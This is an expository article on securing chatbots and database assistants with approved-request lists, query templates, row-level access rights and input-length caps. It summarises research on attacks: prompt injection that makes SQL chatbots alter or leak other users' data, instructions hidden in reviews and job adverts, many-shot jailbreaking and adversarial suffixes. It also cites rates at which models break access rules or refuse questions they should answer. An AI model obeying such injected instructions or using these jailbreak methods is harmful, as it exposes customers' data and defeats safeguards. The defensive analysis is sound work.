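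They describe a version of the furniture shop's chatbot that uses a list of approved requests. They suggest comparing text embeddings by cosine similarity to decide whether a message is similar enough to a listed request.

A text embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, that represents a piece of text. A model learns from large amounts of text to produce similar lists for texts with similar meanings, so "How much is this sofa?" and "What does this couch cost?" should have similar embeddings although they share few words.

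Each embedding can be thought of as an arrow that starts at zero and ends at the point those numbers describe. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b, the formula is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To calculate a · b, the application multiplies each number in a by the corresponding number in b and adds the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The answer is 1 if the arrows point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

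With only two numbers in each embedding, the calculation is short. If a is (3, 4) and b is (4, 3), then a · b is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Both arrows have a length of 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. If b is (4, −3) instead, a · b is 12 − 12 = 0, and the similarity is 0.

The application calculates the similarity between the customer's message and each request on the list. If the highest score exceeds a threshold the developer chose, the application carries out the matching request. Otherwise, it refuses.

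The design is safe only if the application, after finding a match, carries out the request that the developer wrote and ignores the customer's wording. If it used the similarity score only to decide whether to pass the customer's message to an ordinary chatbot, an attacker could again attach a forbidden request to an acceptable one.

Bakke's method stops working when the application runs only the developer's version. A dealer's list would include no action for agreeing to a price, and the chatbot would take the price of a Tahoe from the dealer's records. The shop's chatbot also couldn't write a Python program, because no listed action writes programs.

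### Splitting the message first

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose comparing the whole message with the list. This protects the shop from compound questions but may not serve the customer well. Suppose, for simplicity, that a question about a sofa's price has the embedding (1, 0), a request for a Python program has (0, 1), and a message containing both has (1, 1), which points halfway between them. The combined message then has a similarity of only 0.71 to the approved question about prices. With a threshold of 0.80, the application would refuse the whole message, and the customer would not learn the price.

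If the customer wrote much more about the sofa, the combined embedding might be (3, 1) and the similarity 0.95. The application would then give the price and ignore the other request. A long passage on one subject can also hide a short one on another in real embedding models, though they do not simply average the parts of a message. If an honest customer asks two questions, the application might likewise answer only one, without saying that it ignored the other.

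A developer could deal with this by splitting the message before matching it. This step is an addition to the design in the paper. Take a customer who asks what a sofa costs, whether he can return it, and for a Python program that sorts a list. The application would proceed as follows:

1. A language model divides the message into separate requests and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. "Can I return it?" becomes "Can I return the sofa?"
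2. The application computes an embedding for each request.
3. It compares each embedding with those of all the approved requests and keeps the highest score.
4. It applies the threshold to each score.
5. It runs the matching actions, filling in details such as the name of the sofa only from the shop's own catalogue.
6. It sends the results to the customer, along with a fixed sentence explaining that it cannot help with the rest.

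The scores in this table are invented to show how the steps work.

| Part of the message | Closest approved request | Similarity | Result with a threshold of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the sofa | What does this product cost? | 0.93 | Gives the price |
| Returning the sofa | What is your returns policy? | 0.84 | Gives the policy |
| Python program | How do I assemble this product? | 0.35 | Refuses |

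The customer gets both answers he was entitled to, but no program. An attacker could try to manipulate the model that splits the message, since that model reads the attacker's words. But its output goes only to the matching step, so at worst the application chooses the wrong items from the list.

Splitting can also go wrong without an attacker. If the software cuts a message wherever the word "and" appears, it will break up a question about a table and chairs. A language model doing the splitting should avoid that mistake, but it can still lose the connection between two parts. For example, a customer might ask the shop to cancel her order if it can't arrive by Friday. A careless split would produce a question about the delivery date and an unconditional instruction to cancel, and the application might then cancel an order that could have arrived on time.

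A developer may not need a separate splitting step. In the general form of the action-selector pattern, a language model can choose more than one action for a single message, so it could select both the price and the returns policy. Like a splitter, it would have to identify every request in the message, but the developer would have one fewer component to test. However, a similarity score gives the developer a number to adjust and a record of how close each refused request came to being accepted.

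Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their design by argument and report no threshold, attack success rate or false refusal rate for the furniture shop. They match whole messages, so their analysis doesn't show how well splitting works. A test of splitting would need legitimate messages with several requests as well as attacks, and would have to count the splitter's mistakes separately from the matching step's. It should also include conditional requests like the one about Friday's delivery, since a test that only counted refusals would record that cancellation as a success.

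### How often honest customers are refused

The more requests a message contains, the more likely the application is to wrongly refuse at least one of them. Suppose that it wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and that its errors are independent. It then accepts all three parts of a legitimate three-part message 94.1% of the time (0.98³) and wrongly refuses at least one part 5.9% of the time. For a five-part message, the chance of at least one wrong refusal rises to 9.6%.

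Most of these customers would still get an answer to part of their message. The application would refuse exactly one part in about 5.8% of three-part messages, and more than one part in only about 0.1%. This is a good reason to refuse only the unmatched part, since rejecting the whole message whenever one part failed would leave the customers behind all 5.9% of these messages with nothing.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, however. A customer who writes in a second language or makes many spelling mistakes may have trouble with every part of a message. Errors would affect 6% of three-part messages if they never occurred together and only 2% if they always did, but in the latter case the affected customers would get no answers at all. The 5.9% is therefore close to the maximum, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot repeatedly fails a small group of customers.

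Splitting errors add to the total. If the splitter also garbled 3% of three-part messages, and the customer got an incomplete answer each time, the share with a problem would rise from 5.9% to 8.7%.

A tighter threshold increases false refusals. If it raised the false refusal rate for each part from 2% to 5%, 14.3% of three-part messages would have at least one part wrongly refused. A looser threshold that cut the rate to 0.5% would reduce this to 1.5%. In the sofa example, if the threshold were raised from 0.80 to 0.90, the chatbot would refuse the question about returns, which scored 0.84. If it were lowered to 0.30, the chatbot would accept the request for a Python program and send the customer instructions for assembling a sofa.

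That last result doesn't help the customer, but it does the shop no harm. A loose threshold on a topic classifier lets attacks reach the chatbot, whereas on a list of safe actions it mostly causes irrelevant answers, so the developer can choose a threshold that suits honest customers. The developer can also set different thresholds for different actions, with a low one for opening hours and a high one for cancelling an order.

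Because most customers are honest, even a low rate of wrong refusals can turn many of them away. Brian Levine, a security consultant whom CIO interviewed, advises companies to expect 5% of their traffic to be attempts at misuse. Out of 1,000 messages with one request each, that would be 50 attempts and 950 legitimate requests. An application that wrongly refused 2% of the legitimate requests would turn away 19 honest customers. If it also refused 90% of the attempts, it would refuse 64 messages in total, about three in ten of them by mistake. At a false refusal rate of 5%, it would turn away about 48 honest customers, almost as many as the 50 attempts at misuse.

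### Sensible requests that nobody listed

These calculations assume that the customer's request is on the list in some form. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge, the application will refuse a legitimate request that is very different from everything on the list. For example, a customer might ask whether a sofa's fabric is safe for a cat that chews furniture. If the list has nothing about pets or materials, the closest match may be a question about cleaning.

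Changing the threshold can't solve this, because the application will either refuse the question or, if the threshold is loose enough to accept it, answer with advice on removing stains. The shop needs a new entry on the list, or a person who can take over the conversation. The shop can find missing entries by reading refused requests, but only after a customer has run into each gap.

Writing good entries also takes work. CX Foundation reports that a bank had 15,000 articles for its customer service staff, which Andrew Moorhouse, a consultant, considered unusable in practice. The bank assigned 50 of its best staff to review and rewrite the answers for three months, more than 12 years of work for one person. A furniture shop would need far less work, but someone would have to update the list whenever its prices, promotions or policies changed.

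The restriction also removes much of the appeal of using a language model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that finds and organises files on a computer. They say a fixed list of commands would make it immune to instructions hidden in the files, but most of the work would shift to designing the commands, and the assistant would lose most of its ability to handle loosely worded searches. A shop would lose less if its customers mainly ask about prices and deliveries, but if they come for advice on furnishing a room, a list of approved requests would remove the main reason for having the chatbot.

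### When a wrong match does harm

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that an attacker can manipulate embeddings, but they rely on the listed requests being safe to carry out. This argument is strong when the requests only provide public information, because an attacker who disguises a message as a question about opening hours learns only the opening hours.

The argument is weaker for actions that change something. The furniture chatbot can cancel orders and file returns, which are safe only when the customer wants them. If the application matches "please don't cancel my order" to "cancel my order", it harms the customer even though the action is on the approved list. This mistake is plausible because the two sentences share a topic and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. An attacker could cause the same harm deliberately by tricking a customer into pasting in a prompt.

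The developer can prevent most of this by asking the customer to confirm before the application does anything that is hard to undo. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive actions, but they warn that tired or overloaded people approve things they should not. A shop that asks for confirmation only when a customer cancels, returns or pays for something will probably get more careful answers than one that asks for it on every request.

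Details the customer supplies can also make an approved action unsafe. "Return order number …" is a reasonable entry on the list, but someone could fill in another customer's order number. The request is not disguised, so matching it correctly does not prevent this. The application has to check separately that the order belongs to the logged-in customer.

Actions that are safe individually may be harmful in combination. In their file assistant example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that commands for finding and moving files both seem innocuous, but an attacker could use them together to copy sensitive files to a public drive. At the furniture shop, someone who had got into a customer's account could steal a sofa by combining two ordinary requests, changing the delivery address and ordering a replacement. Splitting makes such combinations easier to request because one message can now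 trigger several actions. A developer should therefore check which actions the application may run together.

The protection also weakens if a language model rewrites the results before the customer sees them, for example to combine the price and the returns policy into a single reply. If the model's input still includes the customer's message at that point, instructions in the message can influence the reply, so the application should remove the customer's words first.

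Even an accurate, approved answer can mislead someone who asked a different question. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a sofa made to her own measurements, and the application matches this to the general question about returns. The application shows her the general policy, which allows returns within 30 days, but the shop doesn't take back custom-made furniture. She may buy the sofa because of this answer, and the Air Canada ruling suggests that a company could be liable for a mistake like this. The shop can reduce the risk by displaying the approved question above the answer, so that the customer can see it isn't the question she asked.

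## Answering database questions from fixed query templates

A shop's chatbot has to look in a database to tell a customer where her order is. A database stores records in tables. A table of orders, for example, has a row for each order and a column for each detail, such as its date or price. Programs use a language called SQL to retrieve the rows that meet certain conditions, and to add, change or delete rows.

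Some developers have the model write the SQL. *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. LangChain sent the model the user's question and the table and column names, and the model wrote a query. LangChain ran the query and sent the results back to the model, which put the answer into ordinary language.

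Classic SQL injection requires knowledge of SQL, but an attacker can make requests to a chatbot connected to a database in plain English. Pedro and colleagues built a job-listing website with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, and asked the chatbot to change another user's phone number and to list everything in the table of users. The model wrote the necessary query in all 30 attempts at each request. These results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had also given the chatbot's database account unlimited rights, so the model was the only safeguard.

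### One question, three designs

Suppose that a furniture shop's customer, logged in as customer 17, asks which of the orders she placed in March haven't arrived yet. A correct query would be:

```
SELECT order_id, item, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 17
  AND ordered_on BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
  AND status <> 'delivered'
```

The query selects three columns from the orders table. The WHERE conditions keep only customer 17's orders from March with a status other than "delivered".

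If the model can write any query, it will probably write something like this. It could also answer unusual questions, such as whether she usually waits longer for chairs than for tables. But nothing guarantees that the query will include her customer number. If a message leads the model to omit that condition, the database returns every customer's orders. A message could also lead the model to write a DELETE command, and the database would then erase them.

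A restricted grammar is a set of rules for which queries the model may write. The shop's grammar might allow only queries that read from the table of orders, using certain columns, comparisons and totals. Software can enforce the grammar as the model writes, by excluding every token that would break a rule. It can also wait until the query is finished, break it into its grammatical parts and reject it if any part is not allowed. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) recommends the second method, along with read-only access and a list of permitted tables.

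With a restricted grammar, the model cannot delete orders or read a table of passwords, as long as the software enforcing the grammar works correctly. It can still combine the permitted parts freely, for example to work out how much the customer has spent on chairs, but it cannot answer a question that requires another table, such as whether her chair is in stock in green. The grammar does not protect other customers' orders, because a query about customer 18 has the same form as one about customer 17.

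A query template is a query that the developer writes in advance, with blanks for the details. Each blank is a typed slot, which accepts only one kind of value, such as a date, a whole number or an enumerated value. The shop could answer the question about March with this template:

```
SELECT order_id, item, status
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = [number from the login]
  AND ordered_on BETWEEN [date] AND [date]
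  AND status IN [any of: paid, packed, shipped, delivered]
```

The model returns only the template's name, two dates and the statuses "paid", "packed" and "shipped". The application checks that each value fits its slot, adds the customer number from the login, and sends the values to the database separately from the query. The application could also choose the template by text similarity, as with the approved requests in the previous section. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention templates like this as a more general form of their action-selector pattern.

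Sending the values separately makes this a parameterised query, the standard remedy for SQL injection. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into SQL, lists parameterised queries among its countermeasures. But Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that they are not enough when the model writes the structure of the query. Parameterised queries protect only the values and assume that the developer wrote the rest, which is true when the query comes from a template.

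An attacker can still make the model choose the wrong template or the wrong dates. With this template, he would see his own orders from the wrong month.

An assistant limited to fixed query templates, like one limited to a list of approved requests, can answer only the kinds of question its developer foresaw. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) makes this objection to predefined queries. Foreseeing the questions is especially hard when the assistant helps analysts explore a company's data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example of such an assistant, in which one user asks which of two products has the better sales outlook. None of the designs they discuss for it relies on templates.

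| Design | What it makes impossible | What can still go wrong | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any query | Nothing | The query reads or changes anything the database account can reach | Only those the data cannot answer |
| Restricted grammar | Commands and tables outside the grammar | The query reads other customers' rows | Those that need other tables or operations |
| Template with typed slots | Queries the developer did not write | The model picks the wrong template or value, or the template itself has a mistake | Those the developer did not foresee |

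### A fixed query that leaked other customers' addresses

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real chatbot that looked up orders by number. The model found the order number in the customer's message and passed it to a function that ran a simple query for that order. The query did not check whether the order belonged to the person asking, so the chatbot gave out other customers' email addresses and shipping details.

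A typed slot would not have prevented this, because the attacker entered real order numbers in the correct format. The numbers were easy to guess because they all had the same prefix followed by six digits, which allows only a million combinations, and the chatbot did not limit how many a user could try.

The developer could have prevented the leak by adding the customer number to the query's conditions, as in the template above. That number has to come from the login. If the model supplied it, a user could claim to be customer 18, and the slot would accept 18 because it is a whole number.

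### Access rights under the user's own identity

Developers make mistakes like this, so it helps if the database also checks who is asking. A developer can give each database account rights to particular tables, columns and operations, and many databases can also restrict access to individual rows. If the orders table has a row restriction, the database returns only the current customer's rows, regardless of who or what wrote the query. The faulty order lookup would then have returned nothing for another customer's order number.

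The rule works only if the application identifies the current customer to the database, but many applications use one shared account for everybody. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Agents Under Attack* that if this account has broader rights than the user, the assistant may reach data the user should not see.

The model must also be unable to change which customer the application identifies. Some applications identify the customer by setting a variable in the database connection, and a model that can write any SQL might write a command that resets it. The model cannot add such a command to a fixed template.

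Pedro and colleagues tested two protections of this kind on a bookshop's website. The first, a database role that could read data but not change it, stopped every attack that tried to alter or delete records, but not those that read other users' records. The second was software that replaced each sensitive table in the model's query with a version containing only the current user's rows. A query for everyone's email address then returned only the user's own. The software stopped both of the attacks that read other users' data and took an average of 1.87 milliseconds.

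Replacing the table is safer than adding a condition to the end of the query, because an OR earlier in the query could let other customers' rows through. But the software has to recognise every way SQL can refer to a table. Pedro and colleagues wrote the software because they mistakenly thought database permissions could apply only to whole tables. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many databases support rights to individual columns, and PostgreSQL, which Pedro and colleagues used, can also restrict rows. Developers should normally use these built-in rules rather than write their own.

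But row rules can produce misleading answers. If a customer asks how many people have bought a certain sofa, and the query can read only her own orders, the answer will be one or zero. A developer who foresees the question can write a template that runs under a different account and returns only the total.

### What templates add to access rights

Access rights do not prevent harm from actions the user is allowed to take. For example, if a customer is allowed to cancel her own orders, an attacker can trick her into pasting in a prompt that cancels them, and the database will accept the cancellation. The attack fails if the assistant has no template for cancelling orders.

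Templates also help to limit the load on a database. Wang and colleagues warn that a valid query can overload it, for example by combining several large tables, and that a model has difficulty predicting the load. A developer can measure how long a template takes to run and limit the range of dates it accepts.

Permitted answers can also reveal a secret when combined. Suppose a manager may see the average salary of any group of employees but not what each person earns. The five people in a department earn an average of £40,000, and the four other than Ann earn an average of £38,000. The manager can calculate that Ann earns 5 × £40,000 − 4 × £38,000 = £48,000 without breaking any access rule. A template that accepts only whole departments would prevent him from asking about the group of four, but he could still compare the department's average before and after Ann leaves.

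A developer can also test a template before anyone uses it, whereas a query the model has just written may run without errors and return the wrong answer. When Fei and colleagues tested GPT-5 without any access rules, its queries returned the correct result for 74% of questions in the set with the simplest databases, 43% in a harder set and 27% in the hardest. Newer models may do better, and most customers ask easier questions. A model filling in a template can still misread a date, but the application can display the dates it used so the customer can spot the mistake.

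### Rules written in a prompt

A developer who wants to keep the assistant flexible might instead write the access rules into the prompt. Pedro and colleagues also tested this by telling the model to write only queries that read data and to refuse everything else. A simple request to ignore these instructions failed, but a message with a made-up record of the forbidden command succeeding got past them in all 30 attempts.

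They then gave the model the current user's number and told it to return only that user's data. When an attacker asked for another user's email address, the model wrote a query that required the row to belong to both users, so the database returned nothing. But when the attacker claimed to be the other user, the model gave out the address every time. The attacks on both rules worked on all seven models tested, although manipulating GPT-4 generally took more elaborate prompts.

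Newer models seem to resist these methods better. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried similar techniques on them without success but did not refine the prompts, so a determined attacker might succeed.

Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. Fei and colleagues put a list of permitted columns and operations into the prompt and asked ordinary questions, some of which the model should have refused. GPT-5 broke the rules on 2.6% of the questions in the simplest set and 17.8% in the hardest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 4.9% and 13.3%. The models also refused some questions they should have answered, up to 4.5% of the total for GPT-5 and 8.6% for Claude.

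Some of the violations Fei and colleagues counted would not have leaked data, because the queries used only permitted columns to answer a question the model should have refused. These made up about two thirds of the violations by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, in the middle set. Removing the forbidden columns from GPT-5-mini's prompt raised its violation rate from 12.7% to 26.8%, as it guessed the names of hidden columns more often and answered more questions that it should have refused. Fei and colleagues argue that the database should continue to enforce the rules, whatever the model does.

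### The same list in a prompt and in code

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested a stricter set of prompt rules, but on requests to web addresses instead of SQL, so their success rates do not apply to database queries. They built a concert website with an assistant that fetched event information from web addresses. The attacker tried to make the assistant fetch internal addresses that outsiders could not reach.

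In four direct attacks, the attacker used the chat to look for internal services, read user records, or change data with or without a visible confirmation. Without the stricter rules, five of the seven models complied with at least one of these attacks. Llama 3.3 70B complied in all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. In a fifth, indirect attack, the attacker hid instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when another user asked about the event.

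The stricter prompt listed the allowed web address patterns and events, and it specified a refusal token, which is a fixed reply to anything outside those limits. It stopped all four direct attacks on every model. With this prompt, the indirect attack's success rate fell from five in ten to zero on GPT-oss 120B but rose from six in ten to ten in ten on Llama. The other five models resisted the indirect attack with both prompts.

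Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack on Llama more effective. But they had also added text to the review falsely saying that the internal address was now on the allow-list, which may explain the increase. They describe no similar change to the direct attacks, so the perfect result against direct attacks may partly reflect weaker attempts. They also made all ten attempts in a single conversation, where earlier replies could influence later ones.

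The experiment still shows the weakness of putting an allow-list in a prompt, because the model has to apply the list and a review can mislead it into treating the list as changed. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that the application check the event against a list and construct the web address. A false announcement in a review then has no effect, because the software that checks the list does not follow instructions in reviews. Similarly, a list of order statuses in a database assistant's prompt is only an instruction to the model, but with a typed slot, the application rejects any value that is not on the list.

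### Instructions hidden in the results

A safe query can still return dangerous text. Pedro and colleagues added a false claim that there were no jobs to a job advert on their test website. When another user asked about vacancies, the chatbot read the advert and repeated the claim. The attack worked every time on a version that ran one query per question and 60% of the time on a version that could run several. On the second version, a different advert made the chatbot change another user's email address while it answered an ordinary question, which could let an attacker take over the account.

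A read-only role prevents the change of address but not the false answer. Pedro and colleagues therefore had a second model check the results for hidden instructions, which added about 0.4 seconds. The check caught the attacks they tried, but they acknowledge that an attacker could also write instructions for the second model.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest keeping the data away from language models. In their design, a model writes the query and the code that analyses the results, but no model reads the results. The assistant then can't check whether the results answer the question and try a different query if they don't.

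Keeping query results from the model is much less of a limitation for a template-based assistant, because the developer already knows which columns each template returns. For example, the application can display a customer's orders in a table without sending them back to the model. If a product description contains hidden instructions, the customer may see strange text, but no model will act on it.

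## How an attacker's control grows with the length of the input

Approved requests and query templates suit applications with a narrow purpose. If an assistant has to accept free text, the simplest restriction left is a limit on input length. This helps only if long messages give an attacker more control than short ones. Researchers have shown this for some attacks and have tried to work out how fast the control grows.

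### Filling the input with examples

At the start of 2023, language models typically accepted about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some accepted a million or more. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic studied an attack that needs these longer inputs. The attacker writes a fake conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, adds the real question at the end, and sends it all as one message. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning, so the model tends to answer the real question as the fake assistant answered the others.

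Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five tested models give the harmful answers. On requests about subjects such as weapons and disinformation, the share of harmful answers was still rising when the messages reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

Anil and colleagues found that the number of examples predicts the attack's strength through this formula:

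−E[log P] = Cn^(−α) + K

n is the number of examples, P is the probability that the model then gives a particular harmful answer, and E means the average over many questions. The minus sign makes the left side positive, because logarithms of probabilities are negative. A smaller value means a stronger attack. C sets the starting level of this value, α sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds examples, and K is the level it approaches as n grows. When K is zero, the relationship is a power law. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same relationship in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model.

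If a cap cuts the number of examples to a quarter, the first term, Cn^(−α), is multiplied by 4^α, so the benefit depends on α. The table uses invented values, with C = 16, α = 0.5 and K = 0, so each cut to a quarter doubles the left side of the formula. The last column converts the left side back into a typical probability.

| Examples | −E[log P] | Typical probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
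| 256 | 1 | 37% |
| 64 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |

The first cut divides the probability of the harmful answer by less than three, while the last divides it by about 55. On these numbers, a cap has to be tight to reduce the probability much. With α = 0.25 and the same starting point, the first cut would reduce the probability only to 24%.

These percentages are meaningful for a yes-or-no question, where the harmful answer is one word. For a long answer, P is the probability of one exact wording, which is tiny even if the model is certain to comply with a different wording. Anil and colleagues therefore also used a classifier to count how often the model complied.

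### What further training changed

Anil and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with further training. Ordinary safety training raised C but did not reduce α. Training on harmless replies to attacks with up to ten examples had the same effect. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer to a short message, but each added example still helped the attacker about as much as before.

With the invented values above, if training doubled C, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to get the same result. An attacker who can send any amount of text can still supply them, but a cap on input length may prevent it. Anil and colleagues accept that such training might suffice for models with a limited input. They doubt that it would last, because combining the examples with another kind of jailbreak lowers C again, so the attack works in a shorter message. They also found that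 larger models tended to have a higher α and to need fewer examples, so a cap that worked for one model might be too loose for a larger one.

In-context learning on harmless tasks follows power laws too. This makes the weakness hard to remove by training, since a model that ignored examples would be worse at harmless tasks that rely on them.

### What a cap would cost

According to Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), limiting input length would be the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. The company preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Anil and colleagues, whose research the post describes, call a length limit undesirable for the same reason.

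A length limit would have to be tight to keep an attacker from including many examples. If the longest messages, at nearly 70,000 tokens, contained 256 examples, each example took about 270 tokens, so a limit of 1,000 tokens would leave room for three. But examples with yes-or-no answers can be much shorter, and 33 of them would fit at 30 tokens each. The same limit would stop an honest user from pasting in a contract or a long chain of emails.

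More recent versions of the attack don't need tens of thousands of tokens. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports average message lengths from 1,647 tokens for a version of Llama 3 8B to 5,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o at 2,649 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 3,052. These lengths include a short defensive text that the researchers added. A cap of 4,000 tokens, the size of an early model's whole input, would have let through the average message in six of the eight tests.

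Anil and colleagues also tested two defences that don't limit the length of the input. In one test with 205 examples, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without either defence. Putting examples of refusals before the message reduced this only to 54%, but putting warnings before and after the message reduced it to 2%. The researchers had not yet measured how much the warnings interfere with ordinary use. For a general assistant, a defence like this looks much more attractive than a length cap, if it still works against attackers who know about it.

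### Counting control in bits

Anil and colleagues measured how often an attacker gets a harmful answer. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) studied the harder goal of dictating the model's exact output.

Fort measured control in bits. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000 bits, or roughly 16. Fort defined attack resistance, χ, as the number of bits an attacker must control in the input to determine one bit of the output. With a higher resistance, the attacker needs more input for the same control.

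Most of his experiments gave the attacker a power that ordinary users lack. A model turns each input token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and Fort changed these numbers directly. He picked a random sequence of tokens as the target and let an optimisation procedure adjust the activations until the model produced exactly that sequence. The longest sequence he could force half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to a, the number of input tokens whose activations he controlled:

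t_max = κa

The constant κ is the number of output tokens that one input token's activations can dictate. From it, Fort calculated the attack resistance:

χ = dp / (κ log₂ V)

Here d is the number of activations per token, p is the number of bits that store each one, and V is the vocabulary size. Pythia-70M, the smallest of the five Pythia models tested, has 512 activations of 16 bits for each token, a vocabulary of 50,304 and a κ of 24.2. Its resistance is therefore 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 21.7.

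The five Pythia models had resistances between 15 and 25, although the largest had 40 times as many parameters as the smallest. Fort considers this surprisingly constant. But three models from other families had resistances of about 27, 29 and 49, so resistance varies more than threefold across all eight models.

A chatbot's user controls the input tokens, but Fort tested this kind of control on only one model, Pythia-70M. He replaced the tokens at the start of a 40-token input one at a time, trying the entire vocabulary at each position. He needed about 12 tokens to force one particular output token and about 33 to force four. On average, he needed about 8.3 input tokens for each output token. Since input and output tokens carry the same number of bits, the resistance, measured in input bits per output bit, was also about 8.3, well below the 21.7 for activations in the same model.

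This difference affects how much control a length cap leaves an attacker. Suppose an application accepts at most 200 tokens, or 3,200 bits at 16 bits per token. With a resistance of 20, typical of the activation experiments, an attacker could dictate 160 bits, or 10 output tokens. With the resistance of 8.3 that Fort measured for tokens, an input of the same length could dictate about 24 output tokens, enough for a sentence.

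Neither number is a guaranteed maximum. The second is an extrapolation from inputs of up to 40 tokens to one five times as long, and the model tested was tiny by current standards. Fort's search also fixed each token before moving to the next, so a better search might have needed fewer tokens.

### Why a short request can still get a long answer

An honest user can ask for a bedtime story in ten tokens and receive a thousand, because the user leaves the choice of words to the model. This doesn't contradict Fort's results. His target sequences were random, so the model was unlikely to produce them on its own and he had to force every token.

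Someone who disguises a harmful request usually does the same. The model already has the information and can write the sentences, so the attacker only has to get it to answer instead of refusing. In the simplest case that is one yes-or-no choice, or one bit of output. At Fort's figure of 8.3 input bits for each output bit, controlling that choice would take about half a token of input. This suggests why putting a request in the past tense was often enough to make GPT-4o answer, although Fort's figure was not meant for choices like this.

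Even a short input can control the exact wording of the output when the model follows the request. A user who asks a chatbot to repeat an embarrassing sentence needs about one input token for each output token, plus a few for the instruction. A 200-token input limit would not prevent this, though it would limit the length of the quotation.

### A theory of how long an attack needs to be

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to calculate the length needed to change a model's behaviour when the attacker doesn't care about the exact words. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

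P = wP₋ + (1 − w)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a text, and P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that its bad and good parts would give to the same text. The bad part's weight before any input is w, which safety training makes small. But if a message is full of sentences typical of the bad part, that part predicts the message better than the good part, so its weight rises and it has more influence on the text that follows.

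Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some message of the following length, in sentences, makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad part alone:

(1/β)(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

β is the least that each sentence favours the bad part over the good one, on average, and ε is how far the model's behaviour may remain from that of the bad part. For example, let w be one in a billion, β be 7 and ε be 0.1. The formula gives (20.7 + 2.3 + 1.4)/7, or about 3.5 sentences. If further training made the bad part a thousand times rarer, the length would rise to about 4.5 sentences. The logarithm is why such a large improvement in training adds so little to the length.

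Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to be disagreeable and used its sentences to prompt the ordinary version, which became disagreeable after about three sentences. This should not be read as a general figure, because becoming disagreeable is a much milder failure than giving instructions for a weapon, and five complete examples of harmful answers had no effect on Claude 2.0 in Anil and colleagues' tests.

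The theory assumes that the mixture fairly describes the model, that the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that each new sentence continues to help distinguish the two parts. If training removed a behaviour completely, w would be zero and the result would not apply. Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two parts from a real model, so they used a specially trained copy as a substitute.

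Wolf and colleagues suggest that limits on length may in theory protect a better-trained model, because it takes a longer message to corrupt. However, their formula gives a length at which a successful attack certainly exists and doesn't rule out shorter ones, so a cap below that length isn't guaranteed to protect the model. They also found signs that safety training increases β as well as reducing w, perhaps because it makes bad behaviour more distinct from good. A higher β shortens the attack, so training could partly undo its own benefit, although they leave this as a conjecture.

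Two extensions of the theory cover system prompts and conversations. If the developer puts a system prompt that encourages good behaviour before the user's message, the length in the formula grows in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies also increase the total text the attacker needs, but the attacker can spread this text over many messages, each of limited length. A cap on the length of each message therefore doesn't limit the attacker's total text unless the developer also limits the number of turns.

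### Training on short attacks

A developer who trains a model to resist attacks has a similar problem with length, because long attacks take more computation to generate. Fu, Ding and colleagues studied this in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that a search procedure adds to the end of a harmful request to make the model answer it.

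One paper argues that protection depends on √M_test / M_train, where M_test is the length of the attacker's suffix and M_train is the length of the suffixes used in training. If the attacker's suffix became four times as long, the training suffixes would need to be only twice as long to keep the same protection. The proof covers a simplified, single-layer model that solves regression problems, so the evidence that the result applies to real language models comes from the paper's experiments.

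In five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every test. This training took 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50-token suffixes. When the attacker used the same search method as the training, the success rate rose and fell with the predicted ratio in all five models. With other search methods, the relationship was often weak or absent, in some cases because the training had stopped nearly every attack.

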